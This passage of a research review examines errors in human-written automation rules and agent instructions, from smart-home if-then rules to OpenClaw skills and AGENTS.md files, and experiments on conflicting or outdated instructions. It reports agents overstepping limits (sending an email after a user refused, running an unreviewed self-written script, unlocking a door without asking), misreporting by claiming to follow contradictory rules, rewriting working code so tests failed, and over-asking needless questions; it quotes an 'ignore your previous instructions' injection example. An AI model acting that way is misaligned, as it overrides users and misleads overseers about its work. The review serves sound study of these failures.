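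Only 12 participants wrote a rule that worked. Nine used the time reaching 9:00 am as the event and being at work as the state. The other three wrote something close to "if the time is between 8:00 and 9:00 am and I arrive at work". Huang and Cakmak count both versions as correct, but the two rules can behave differently. A worker who arrives at 7:30 and stays gets an email only from the nine o'clock version. If she arrives at 8:40 and is out buying coffee at nine, she gets one only from the version with a time window. A checking program could prove that the rule with two events will almost never run, but it could not determine which of the two repairs she would prefer.

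Another task was to set the thermostat to 72°F when the temperature outside was below 40°F and keep it off otherwise. Of the 33 people who wrote a rule to set the thermostat, only 6 also wrote one to turn it off again. The other 27 may have forgotten, or they may have thought the platform would do it. When Huang and Cakmak later asked about a similar rule triggered by snow, 15 of the 42 participants expected the thermostat to turn off when the snow stopped. Even if all 15 were among the 27, this expectation would not explain the other 12 omissions. A message that the thermostat will stay on would correct the false expectation and remind those who forgot.

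Some people left out a condition that the task had given them. They were asked to write a rule that would send an email if someone was in the house between 9:00 and 5:00, when everybody was at work. Eight of the 42 wrote a rule that sent an email whenever the sensor detected motion, at any hour. Huang and Cakmak speculate that these people were thinking of home alarms, which residents switch off by hand when they come in. If so, they relied on a habit that they did not mention in the rule.

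Even after practice in writing rules, many people could not predict what a rule would do. After the five tasks, they read a rule that turned on the lights if they arrived home and the time was between 6:00 and 11:00 pm. Only 24 of 42 correctly said that the lights would stay off if they arrived at 5:00. In the first experiment, 85% of answers about rules with one event and one state were correct, but the list of answers offered only two ways for the event and the state to coincide, so this figure probably overstates how well people understand these rules.

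### Noticing and repairing a fault

A survey of 447 people recruited through Prolific tested whether they could state general requirements for a smart home, recognise undesirable patterns in rules and correct faulty rules. Success varied widely with the scenario. More than 90% of participants wrote an appropriate requirement in some scenarios, and nobody did in others. Participants did not always object to the patterns that checking tools flag as undesirable. They may have missed a fault, or the rule may have done what they wanted.

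Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, watched people repair rules from start to finish. They wrote five sets of nearly correct rules and loaded them into a three-dimensional simulation of a house. In one set, a light came on when the room was already bright. In the others, a blind opened when it was dark outside, a light came on too late in winter, and a garage door and an entrance gate sometimes stayed open.

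Thirty people in the United States, some with programming experience, tried to repair all five sets. The researchers gave participants a tutorial, told them what was going wrong but not why, and had them act out daily routines in which the faults appeared. This made the faults much easier to notice than they would be at home, where a fault might not appear for weeks.

Ten of the participants had only an ordinary rule editor to work with. In four of the five tasks, no more than two of them produced a completely correct repair. Five succeeded in the winter light task, which only required changing a time from 6:20 to 4:00 pm.

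The most common obstacle was misunderstanding the parts of a rule. Rules in this system have the form IF an event happens, WHILE a state holds, THEN act. This misunderstanding occurred in 21 of the 50 attempts made without help, and all 21 failed. Some participants read the IF part as a state that the system keeps checking. Others treated WHILE as a second IF. They added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule to make it also run at ten, but the rule then almost never ran. One participant wrote a rule to arm the alarm at 11 pm while the gate was closed, and thought it would also close the gate.

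In seven attempts, people wrongly assumed that separate rules were connected. To stop the blind opening at night, some added a rule to close it at 10 pm. The new rule closes the blind once, but the original rule can still open it later. Other participants thought that the system ran the rules in the order listed, or that a WHILE condition attached to one rule restricted them all.

People also made mistakes because they lacked information that the rules do not contain. Lessons about events and states would not have prevented these mistakes. In 14 attempts, people chose devices that could not solve the problem. Four of the ten people working on the blind did not know that the house had an outdoor light sensor, so they could not write the condition that would have fixed the problem. Others thought that a motion detector senses whether someone is present, but it senses only movement.

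Programming experience helped modestly at best, and its correlation with success fell just short of statistical significance. Experience could also mislead people. Seven people gave up on the garage door task because they insisted on using a loop that repeatedly checked a sensor, which the system does not support, and six of them had programmed before. The solution was a single rule that closes the door when the sensor stops detecting something.

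### What help changed

The other 20 participants used one of two tools that write repairs for the user. They picked a device and said whether one of its actions should happen more or less often. Ten people then marked on a timeline of past events when the action should or should not have happened. For the other ten, the program inferred those moments from their manual corrections, such as switching off a light just after a rule had turned it on. Both tools searched for rule changes that fitted this evidence and offered several to choose from.

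People who marked the timeline did significantly better than people without help in three of the five tasks. The tool that relied on manual corrections gave a significant advantage in only one. It had few corrections to use when the garage door or the gate stayed open, because nobody was there to close it. For the gate, it never produced a correct repair.

The tools helped most when participants misunderstood the parts of a rule. Nobody in this group who worked alone succeeded, but 14 of 23 attempts with the timeline did, as did 12 of 20 with the tool based on manual corrections. Participants using the tools still held their mistaken ideas, but they did not have to write the repair themselves.

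Participants still had to judge the repairs, which requires predicting what a rule will do. Both tools could produce the right repair for the window blind, but only 50 to 60% of participants chose it. In 10 of the 100 attempts with a tool, the participant rejected every correct repair offered. One woman rejected a change that would have kept the blind closed, because she thought its extra WHILE condition would make the blind open more often. In 46 of the 100 attempts, participants misread the generated rules, taking "above" for "below" or the office sensor for the outdoor one. This happened in only one of the 50 attempts without help, probably because people read rules less carefully when they have not written them.

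Zhang and colleagues built a display showing what each proposed repair would have done in the past, but participants consulted it in only 9 of the 100 attempts. Attempts in which participants marked the timeline also took longer, about 11 minutes on average compared with 5 for people working alone. Participants rated all three versions about equally usable, even though they succeeded much more often with some than with others, so a company that relied on user ratings would have little reason to add the tools.

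### Which words separate events from states

Huang and Cakmak suggested that platforms could prevent some of these errors by warning users, for instance when they add a second event, or by offering to create the rule that undoes an action. They also proposed using different words for the two kinds of trigger, such as "if" or "when" for events and "while" or "as long as" for states.

Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023), in *Language and Temporal Aspects*, explored that proposal with 11 Italian speakers who had never programmed. Participants thought aloud as they read 24 everyday situations and completed an instruction for each by choosing one of five conjunctions and one of three verb forms. Half of the situations called for an event (close the window when rain starts) and half for a state (keep the umbrella open while it is raining).

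The participants associated "as soon as" with a single instant and "while" with something that lasts. They used "if" and "when" for both. One person took "when" to mean "as soon as" in an instruction about someone starting to speak, then used it for the whole of a rain shower. "As long as" also suggested duration, but it made people think about the end too. One participant said that once it stopped raining, you could close the umbrella. A platform that used "as long as" for states might therefore lead users to expect that actions undo themselves when the state ends.

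Verb forms also helped. "It starts to rain" conveyed an instant and "it is raining" a duration, while "it rains" could mean either. These findings are suggestive at best, because the sample was tiny and the instructions revealed the intended answers by including "immediately" in actions meant for events and starting actions meant for states with "keep".

In a larger study published in 2025, Andrao and colleagues found that 85 non-programmers tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. But their results indicate that "when" may not help people tell the two apart any better than "if" does. This counts against half of Huang and Cakmak's proposal. It also suggests that readers of a Home Assistant rule such as "When the bedroom drops below 18°C" learn more about timing from the verb "drops" than from "when".

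Clearer wording may not be enough to prevent these errors. Zhang and colleagues' system used WHILE for states, and a tutorial had explained the difference, but misunderstanding the parts of a rule was still the most common obstacle for people without help.

### Writing automations in everyday language

When a language model writes the rule, the user no longer has to choose between "I arrive at work" and "I am currently at work". Chan and colleagues studied rules written this way. In their first experiment, 40 people in the United States, about two-thirds of them frequent users of language models, described household reminders to a chat assistant. One reminder was their own idea, and five came from short stories about people with problems such as forgetting food in the microwave or worrying about a stove. The assistant asked for missing details, and a language model turned the result into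 a small program.

The researchers counted a reminder as correct if the program fully matched the wish that the participant had expressed by the end of the conversation. By this measure, 45.5% of the 233 reminders were correct. They then redesigned the system, replaced most of its GPT-4o components with GPT-5, and tested it with ten new people. Of these participants' 60 reminders, 76.7% were correct. These figures measure how well the system converted requests, not how well people expressed them. Because the design and the models changed together, it is unclear which contributed more to the improvement.

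Some errors become unlikely when a system generates the program from a person's request. Someone who asks for a reminder to wash her hands when she gets home does not have to know whether arriving is an event, because the generated program handles that. In Chan and colleagues' first experiment, the system got 23 of 30 hand-washing reminders right. They did not have anyone write the same reminders by hand, so their results cannot show how many errors the system prevents.

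Participants still differed in what they meant. For the hand-washing story, some asked for a reminder every time they arrived home, and others asked for one every time they arrived home from work. Both requests are clear, but on a day off only the first would produce a reminder. If someone says the first but means the second, even a perfect conversion of her request into a rule will leave out the condition about work.

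The conversion also introduced mistakes that were not in people's requests. When a request mentioned the microwave, the first system tended to base the reminder on the microwave's sensor, whatever the person had asked for. Twelve people wanted a reminder that depended on a sequence, such as three minutes after the food was done, and the system got two of these right. It also wrote faulty programs for many requests that gave an explicit time. When someone wanted a reminder to take supplements after dinner, it treated every meal as dinner.

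The redesigned assistant asked more specific questions, such as whether to send the reminder when the microwave finished or at a particular time. The share of correct microwave reminders rose from 4 of 31 to 7 of 9. For the supplements, the share fell from 22 of 31 to 4 of 9, although nine conversations are too few to show that the new system was worse at this. Newer models would probably make fewer of these conversion mistakes.

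In the conversation, people changed their requests to fit the system's limits although their needs stayed the same, and a more capable model would not by itself solve this problem. For the story about the stove, people typically asked for a reminder before leaving the house. The first system refused because it could not predict when someone was about to leave, and many of them settled for a reminder at a fixed time. The scoring used this final request, so a reminder at 8 am would count as correct even if the person left at 7:30 with the stove on.

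Everyday language can also make mistakes harder to notice. Participants in the first experiment approved a plain English restatement of their reminder, and the assistant ended the conversation before another model had finished writing the program. They gave the system a good average usability score, 79.8 out of 100, although more than half of their reminders were wrong. To find a mistake before a reminder failed, they would have had to read a Python function, whereas people who write if-then rules themselves can reread what they wrote.

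## Errors found in instructions and rules already in use

In the experiments, researchers supplied most of the tasks, so they could compare each rule with what its writer was supposed to want. People who write rules for their own homes or projects seldom record what they want anywhere except in the rules. Researchers who collect such rules can see which faults occur in practice, but they often have to guess whether the writer would call them faults. They also depend on what writers have made public, much of which comes from software developers.

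### Home automations that failed

The Home Assistant forum is an unusually good source because people who ask for help there usually explain what they were trying to do. For *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, Anik, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined 438 discussions of automations from March to August 2022. They kept the 190 that they could follow and in which the person asking had posted a configuration file and accepted an answer that led to a concrete repair. In 129 of these, the person had written an automation that did not work. In 52, they wanted to know how to build one, and in 9, how to improve one that already worked.

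It is unclear how many of these people could program. The 2024 paper calls them end users and suggests that many Home Assistant users have no programming background, but the journal version, *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2025), calls them programmers. They wrote in YAML, a text format with strict rules about spacing and quotation marks, so they were probably more technical than people who pick triggers from a menu.

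The table adds up the journal version's figures for the different parts of a rule. It leaves out some smaller categories, and a few automations had more than one fault.

| Fault | Cases (of 129 automations) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value to match | 34 | A rule waits for a switch to change to "On", but the platform's name for that state is "on" |
| Data read or calculated wrongly | 34 | A warning should include a freezer's temperature, but the rule refers to the sensor in the wrong way |
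| Wrong format | 20 | Misplaced quotation marks or spaces |
| Wrong type of trigger, condition or action | 16 | A rule uses a kind of trigger that cannot take its waiting time from a setting |
| Faulty conditions | 8 | Two conditions can never be true together |
| Missing condition | 3 | A rule sends the same message again and again |

Most of these people knew what they wanted but got the platform's vocabulary wrong. A checker with a list of each device's states could have found the switch owner's mistake without asking her anything, but the checkers available at the time did not do this. Anik and colleagues ran six of them, including Home Assistant's own, on the faulty files. Together, the six found only 14 of the 129 known faults, and they reported only formatting problems. Such problems matter least to an operator who writes in plain English, because a language model can read her instructions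 however she spaces them.

Some of the faults were ones that people also made in experiments. One owner wanted lights to come on only at night, and gave the conditions "after sunset" and "before sunrise". Home Assistant applies both to a single calendar day. "Before sunrise" covers midnight to sunrise, and "after sunset" covers sunset to midnight, so no moment meets both and the lights never come on. A program that uses Home Assistant's definitions can prove this. Joining the two conditions with "or" would cover the whole night.

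Another owner confused an event with a state. The owner's morning routine was supposed to wait until it was bright enough outside and then turn off the lights. It used a command that waited for the brightness to rise past a chosen level, so if it was already bright when the routine began, the routine kept waiting. The fix was to use a similar command that continues at once if the brightness is already above the level.

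The missing conditions were harder to see. One rule sent a phone message when a washing machine's power use had been below 0.1 watts for more than two minutes. The power sensor sometimes stopped reporting briefly, and each time it recovered, the rule ran again, so the owner got a new message every few minutes. The fix was to add a condition that the sensor's previous report had also been a number. Nothing in the original rule shows that this condition is missing, and the owner probably would not have thought of it before the messages started to arrive.

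None of the forum study's 19 categories of fault is a conflict between two automations, although *SmartHomeSecure* (2026), a paper on repairing such files with language models, cites the study as having observed such conflicts. The forum is a poor place to look for them, since people who ask for help usually post only the automation that failed.

The forum also can't show how often automations fail. The 129 cases are 68% of the discussions the researchers kept, and people with working automations have little reason to post.

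### Rules that may share too much

An older and much larger collection of rules comes from IFTTT, where people need little technical skill to write one. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) examined 19,323 different rules that users had published, mostly for others to reuse. It introduced a method for flagging rules that could leak information or give less trusted people control over something. Cobb and colleagues later applied this method to the rules of 28 users.

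Researchers classed 49.9% of the rules they examined as potentially unsafe, according to their presentation of the work. One rule published every photo from a phone's front camera on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Another changed the owner's phone wallpaper to the most popular picture in a Reddit photography forum, so strangers could in effect choose the wallpaper.

Surbatovich and colleagues also estimated how often one rule would trigger another. Among users with 30 rules, at least two on average would form a chain, and more than half of these chains included a potentially unsafe rule. IFTTT did not show users these chains, so a person could read each of her rules carefully and still not know about them.

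The 49.9% figure refers to suspected problems, because the researchers had the published rules but could only guess what the owners wanted from them. When the researchers did not know a setting, such as whether an online folder was private, they assumed that other people could see it. They also acknowledge that someone whose rule posts her daily step count on Twitter may want people to see it.

One of their examples combines a real rule with an imagined user. A woman on a road trip turns on a rule that uploads every photo from her phone to Flickr. After the trip, she forgets about the rule and photographs her passport, and the rule publishes the picture. The rule did what she wanted during the trip but became wrong afterwards because she had not given it an end date. A checker could have warned her on the first day that her photos would be public, but she would have dismissed the warning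 because she wanted them to be public then.

Cobb and colleagues could judge intent a little better because they had two sources besides the rules. One was the title that the owner could give each rule. The program treated a rule that sends email through Gmail as outgoing communication because it could write to anyone, but the title "Have Alexa email you your shopping list" suggests that the emails went only to the owner. Another rule sent a text message whenever a new item appeared in a news feed. The program could not identify who wrote the feed, but the rule's title was "Text me if the CDC reports a zombie outbreak", and the CDC, the American public health agency, is unlikely to abuse its ability to trigger the texts.

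The researchers also asked the owners about 41 rules that read or changed files in online storage, and every owner answered that the files were private. A short question settled what the program could not determine from the rules. These owners were not typical members of the public, since 27 of the 28 were men and nearly all had a degree.

Reading the rules in context also revealed a problem that the program did not check for. Many rules monitored relatives, friends or neighbours who might not know that a device was recording what they did. The program assessed each rule only against the interests of the person who installed it, who may have been content with the monitoring.

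### Safety rules that agents broke

*No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that people had already published on the public marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Unlike the skills that shop owners write in Gorgias, each OpenClaw skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file of plain-language instructions, often with small programs that the agent can run. Most people who publish these skills are developers.

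On 7 March 2026 the marketplace held 13,433 skills. Li and colleagues selected 402 that contained explicit safety rules, could change or delete something, handled sensitive material such as passwords or financial data, and came with working code. For each skill, a testing program wrote requests that a legitimate user might make and gave them to an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system where the agent's actions have no real consequences. The program recorded what the agent did and checked for errors such as deleting a document without first asking the user.

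In 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%), the agent broke at least one of the skill's safety rules. This share doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the program kept changing its requests to get closer to a violation, ran each one three times, and counted a violation if it appeared in any run. Some requests also contained claims that the agent could not check, such as that the matter was urgent. Li and colleagues count these as ordinary requests because honest users say such things too, but the share would probably have been lower without them. The 402 skills were also unusual in having safety rules to break, so the result doesn't extend to the other 13,000 skills.

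Li and colleagues then read through the violations and found six recurring defects in how people had written the skills.

The first error is leaving words such as "confirm", "verify", "sensitive" and "critical action" undefined. One skill for Google Workspace required the agent to summarise its plan and ask for a "yes" before sending an email. In a test, the simulated user supplied the subject and text, saw the summary and then refused to continue. The agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by supplying the details. The skill's author had not written that only a clear "yes" after the summary counts, presumably because it seemed too obvious. Li and colleagues blame the text, though a better model might have understood the refusal without a definition.

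Other safety rules cover too little. A skill for managing remote computers required confirmation before the agent added a machine, but not before it removed one. The author may have forgotten about removals or thought them harmless. Whether the omission is an error therefore depends on what the author intended, unlike in the email case, where nobody could want a refusal to count as consent.

A third group of rules are written as if a person were at a keyboard. One skill required "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before the agent deleted anything. To a developer, interactive mode means that a program prints a question and waits for somebody to type an answer. An agent can reach its user through a chat but has no keyboard prompt, so it is unclear whether the condition applies. Li and colleagues attribute five violations to rules of this type.

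Five more came from rules that depend on something missing from the folder, such as a script or a list of approved sources. One skill for security audits required the agent to run a script immediately, but the author had not included it. The agent wrote its own script and ran it without anyone reviewing it. The instruction was clear, but the author had made a factual mistake about the software, much like the Home Assistant user who wrote "On" for "on". A program could find this mistake by comparing the file names in the instructions with the files in the folder.

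In ten skills, the warnings came after the steps they were meant to govern. The quick-start steps in a skill for a cryptocurrency service included a command that replaces an account's keys. The warning that this command is destructive came later, under the security notes, and by then the agent had already acted. Moving a warning does not change the set of behaviours the instructions allow, and a reader who finished the file before doing anything would have no trouble with it. The error is only in the order, so a checker that compares only the meanings of the rules would miss it.

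The last defect is a contradiction. A payments skill forbade the agent to collect sensitive personal information, but its sign-up procedure required a contact's name, email address and phone number. An encryption skill told the agent never to write temporary files, but its encryption program could only write results to a file. Agents given such rules followed one and claimed to have followed both. A checker could prove the contradiction in the encryption skill if it had a description of the encryption program. The payments skill's rules contradict each other only if a phone number counts as sensitive, which the author did not say.

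Li and colleagues give counts for only three of the six defects, and one violation can involve several, so their results do not show which defect is most common. They do show that such defects can be hard to spot. A second language model judged the wording of every safety rule in the 402 skills. In 46 of the 120 skills with violations, it rated every safety rule as well written. One highly rated rule required the agent, in "critical domains", to inform the user, ask, wait for approval and only then act, but it did not specify which domains were critical.

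Operators without technical training could make most of these mistakes. A shop owner might tell her agent to check "suspicious" refunds with her without defining "suspicious", or add a warning at the bottom of a long page, where it may come too late. She is less likely to refer to a missing script. It is unknown how often such operators make these mistakes, because developers wrote most of the skills and the test covered only skills with code.

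### Conflicts, clutter and old drafts

Contradictions also turn up in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses one file from each of 100 popular open-source projects, collected in January 2026. Thirty-nine were AGENTS.md files and 61 were CLAUDE.md files, which serve the same purpose for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Software developers wrote the files with some help from the agents, because many coding agents can draft a first version.

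In software research, a "smell" is a feature that often accompanies a problem but does not prove that one exists. The researchers drew up their list from 14 online articles and documentation pages about writing instruction files. They found two of the smells with simple counts and the other four with a language model, and one researcher then reviewed each case the model had flagged.

| Smell | Meaning | Flagged | Confirmed |
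|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | The file repeats style rules that other software already enforces | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | The file has 200 lines or more | 42 | Not applicable |
| Skill leakage | The file includes instructions that only a few tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has changed the file since its creation | 24 | Not applicable |
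| Blind reference | The file mentions another document without saying what it is for | 16 | 14 |

Of the 100 files, 91 had at least one smell, but the problem is less serious than that number suggests because the most common smells are forms of clutter. For example, an instruction to indent code by two spaces is correct but unnecessary when a formatting program will do so anyway. This is overspecification, which was also common in the rewards people wrote for a robot with a suitcase. According to the articles behind the list, clutter costs money and draws the agent's attention away from important instructions. Dos Santos and colleagues did not run agents on the files, so their study can't show how much damage the clutter does.

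The 16 conflicts are more clearly errors. One project's file had an instruction to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, another to create them in `packages/components`. A component cannot be in both folders, but only the project's developers can say which one they meant.

Conflicts were concentrated in long files. Of the files with conflicting instructions, 81% had 200 lines or more, compared with 42% of all files. Part of the reason may be that long files have more pairs of instructions that could conflict. Twenty instructions make 190 pairs, and 200 make 19,900. Long files may also have had more authors, who each added something without rereading the rest.

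The 24 unchanged files are weaker evidence of a problem. Dos Santos and colleagues counted unchanged files to find drafts that an agent had written and nobody had reviewed, but this count would also include a good short file that a developer wrote by hand and never needed to alter. All 24 projects had received other changes since the file was created, and two had received more than 1,500, so some of the instructions had probably gone out of date. Operators who let a builder's model draft their agent's instructions could also end up with outdated ones if their business changes and nobody updates the draft.

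Developers seem to rarely discuss these matters. The researchers looked at 383 proposed changes that touched the files and found 17 with a substantial discussion between people about them. Only two of those discussions concerned a problem on the list.

### Omissions that leave no trace

Few of the faults these studies found are omissions. Only three of the 129 failed home automations lacked a condition, and none of the six smells is a missing instruction. Li and colleagues found safety rules that covered too little, but they acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rule that is absent. They tried to compensate by testing every skill against a few general rules, such as asking before a deletion, whether or not its author had written them. This catches only omissions that the researchers thought of, and it assumes that every author would want the rule.

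Omissions were common in the experiments on if-then rules, where researchers knew what people were trying to write. People may be more careful in their own homes, but much of the difference in omissions between the experiments and rules already in use could come from how researchers collect evidence. A reader of an instruction file can see that it names two folders for the same component, but can't tell what its author forgot to add.

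This should be less of a problem with the Home Assistant forum, because the people who posted there explained what they wanted. But they had to notice a failure first. An owner soon finds out that her lights never come on, whereas a rule that runs when it shouldn't in some rare situation may go unnoticed for months. If she does notice, she may add the missing condition herself and never post about it.

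A file's history could reveal some of what its author first left out. In documentation that dos Santos and colleagues quote, Anthropic advises developers to update the file when Claude makes the same mistake twice or when they type the same correction again. Each such addition records something the author wanted but had not written. Seventy-six of the 100 files had changed since their creation, and 17 of them had between 16 and 20 recorded versions. Researchers could sort these changes by cause to count the omissions that developers had repaired, though not the ones that nobody had noticed yet.

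It is also hard to tell from these collections how much harm faulty instructions do. The forum discussions are first-hand accounts of automations that went wrong because of their owners' rules, but the cases Anik and colleagues describe are mostly nuisances, such as the repeated messages about the washing. Li and colleagues found more alarming failures, all in a sandbox. They reported previously unknown violations in 26 skills, and by the time they submitted their paper, the maintainers or the marketplace had confirmed three. One of these skills let an agent unlock a front door without asking, and the marketplace treated the problem as urgent and temporarily hid the skill.

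That case also shows why it can be hard to blame an operator's wording. The instructions for the door plainly required the agent to ask first, and the main faults were in the accompanying program. To show that an instruction caused a real loss, an investigator would need the instruction, a record of what the agent did and some evidence of what the operator wanted. Otherwise, the model misreading the instruction or a software fault could explain the loss just as well.

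None of these studies examined reward functions or graders that customers of AI services had written. Researchers could collect rules, skills and instruction files because people had published them, but a customer's grader normally stays in a private cloud account with the customer's training data. Experiments are therefore still more useful evidence of how people write rewards, even though the participants were working on someone else's task.

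## Experiments on how AI agents act on faulty instructions

A faulty instruction may do no harm if the agent notices the fault and asks about it. Recent experiments gave agents instructions with a known fault to test whether they do this. Researchers wrote the instructions, usually with help from language models, and used none written by operators. The results therefore show how particular models respond to faults but do not measure how often operators make them.

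### Finding a conflict and mentioning it

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 requests for everyday writing, such as an email asking a software developer for a demonstration. GPT-4o added requirements about content, length, wording and style, then others that contradicted them. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Student annotators checked the results and reworded any clash that depended on interpretation, such as "brief" against "150–200 words", so every planted conflict was meant to be a logic-detectable error.

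The researchers first asked each model whether an instruction contained a conflict. Some instructions had one conflict and the others had none. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real conflicts that a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 67.1%, barely above the 66% or so that a model would score by always answering "yes". Even models with good scores raised false alarms. Judging from its scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every conflict in five of the nine categories, but also reported a conflict in 26 of the 100 instructions that had none.

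In a second test, the models only had to carry out the instructions. When these contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them in 45% of cases, either by asking the user what to do (36%) or by choosing for itself and saying so (9%). DeepSeek-R1, the best at finding conflicts, also did not mention them in most cases.

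He and colleagues then told four of the models to look for conflicts before answering and to ask about any they found. The table shows the results for instructions with one conflict or none.

| Model | F1 when asked about conflicts | Silent about a conflict, no reminder | Asks about a conflict, with reminder | Asks needlessly, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 97% | 96% | 40% |
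| GPT-4o-mini | 83.6% | 98% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 78% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.0% | 93% | 84% | 22% |

GPT-4o's response to the reminder shows that it could already find the conflicts. A likely reason it did not mention them earlier is that it treated writing the requested email as its task, and a model can write a plausible email without comparing the requirements with each other. The experiment did not test this explanation.

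If 50 of 1,000 requests contained a conflict, GPT-4o with the reminder would ask questions on 48 of them and on roughly 380 of the other 950. A user who got about eight needless questions for every useful one would probably stop reading them.

### Noticing a fault and acting anyway

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that operate apps by looking at the screen. For the test, language models rewrote ordinary instructions so that the requested action contradicted its purpose, such as pressing the delete button to save a file, and people checked the rewrites. Each model was supposed to stop and report the problem.

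GPT-5 stopped in 4.4% of 822 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped most often, in 31.5%. AgentCPM-GUI, which had the highest success rate on ordinary instructions, stopped in 0.2%. Some agents mentioned the contradiction in their reasoning but carried out the action anyway.

These figures probably make the agents look worse than they were, because only stopping counted as correct. An agent that was told to press "delete" to save a file, and pressed "save" instead, would have failed the test even though it did what the user wanted. The researchers also counted how often agents went ahead, but they recorded only the type of action, so pressing either button would count as a click. The results therefore don't show how many agents did something harmful and how many quietly corrected the mistake.

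Telling the agents to check before acting raised the share of correct stops to 50.6% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their success on ordinary instructions hardly changed, so the reminder did not cause frequent false alarms here, unlike in the writing tasks. Even with the reminder, AgentCPM-GUI still stopped in fewer than 1% of cases.

Huang and colleagues also compared some models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) for sound and contradictory versions of the same instructions, and found a consistent difference. When their program detected this difference, it shifted the activations towards stopping. Qwen3-VL-32B stopped in 47.0% of cases with the reminder alone and in 84.2% with both the reminder and the program. Its success on ordinary instructions was only one point lower with both than with neither. The model's activations therefore contained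 usable information about the contradiction that had often failed to affect what it did. An operator who rents a model from a provider can't use this remedy, because it requires access to the model's internals.

The remedy also worked less well when a problem appeared only after several steps, such as when the agent opened a page and found that the item it had to select was missing. In 50 such tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly 2% of the time without help and 36% of the time with the full remedy.

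### Which of two conflicting instructions wins

An agent that doesn't report a conflict between two instructions still has to follow one of them. Which one it follows could depend on each instruction's position, its label, or the role of the message that contains it. Chat models receive text in messages with different roles. The operator's instructions usually go in the system message, the customer's text in a user message, and the results of searches and other programs in tool messages. A label is ordinary text that names a source, such as "Operator policy for this deployment".

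In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these three things while keeping the wording of the instructions the same. They used 1,080 scenarios written by Claude Opus 5 agents, in which up to five instructions demanded incompatible results, such as different ways of capitalising a field name. They tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran most of the models both with and without a reasoning step, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies in all.

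Among replies that obeyed one of two conflicting instructions, 72 to 95% obeyed the earlier one when both were in the same message, but only 23 to 63% did when they were in separate messages.

The shop owner would normally put her two refund rules in one message. If a premium customer asked for $150, these models would probably follow her approval rule because she wrote it first. She may not realise that the order matters, but if she swapped the rules, the customer would probably get the money at once.

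She also could not safely use order to set priorities. In He and colleagues' writing tasks, models were more likely to follow a conflicting requirement if it came later, whereas the other study found the opposite. The two studies used different models and tasks, and He and colleagues' instructions were much longer, so it is unclear which difference reversed the effect.

Models did not reliably follow a policy placed in the system message. When a later message contradicted the operator's line, Qwen 3 followed the operator's line 6 to 17% of the time and Qwen 3.5 did so 12 to 42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system messages highest, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user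 message. The system role may not be the cause, because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, next to the policy.

Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for words that warn the user about a conflict or express doubt. For each model they tested, they found such words in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. They did not test the hosted models behind products such as ChatGPT.

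An operator can also state which instruction takes priority. When each instruction was numbered and Qwen3.5-122B was told that the lowest number wins, it followed that rule in 76% of the replies that chose an option when it answered without the reasoning step, and in 95% with it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used as many as 12 priority levels in one task. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. The test was severe because the coding tasks had about ten conflicts each, and a model passed only if it got every one right. The low pass rates are a reason to avoid long lists of ranked rules, but they don't show that these models would mishandle one clearly stated exception.

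### Instructions that have gone out of date

A correct instruction can become wrong over time. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file specified a command called `print` for progress messages, while all the code used a system called `logging`. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol, then each added a feature to every project.

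The agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code pointed out the mismatch in 79 of its 80 final replies, but had usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned the mismatch in only two of its 80. In 20 runs it also rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu think this happens because the model receives the file as an instruction, but receives the code as the output of a tool that reads files. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a web page containing the words "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. The same ranking places an outdated line in the file above the code.

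The remedy was a one-sentence addition to the user's instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code where it disagreed with the documentation and to list the disagreements in its final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, no agent rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed. Both agents reported mismatches in every run. This fits the explanation about ranking, but an explicit order to prefer the code might well have worked whatever the cause.

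Whether the agent was wrong to follow the file depends on what the developers wanted. The researchers had decided that the file was out of date, but nothing in the project showed this. A team that had just chosen to move from `logging` to `print`, and had so far changed only the file, would have the same project and would want the agent to follow the file. For that team, the extra sentence would make the agent do the wrong thing. The report of mismatches would be useful to both teams, since either could use it to correct whichever source was wrong.

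### Conditions that nobody wrote

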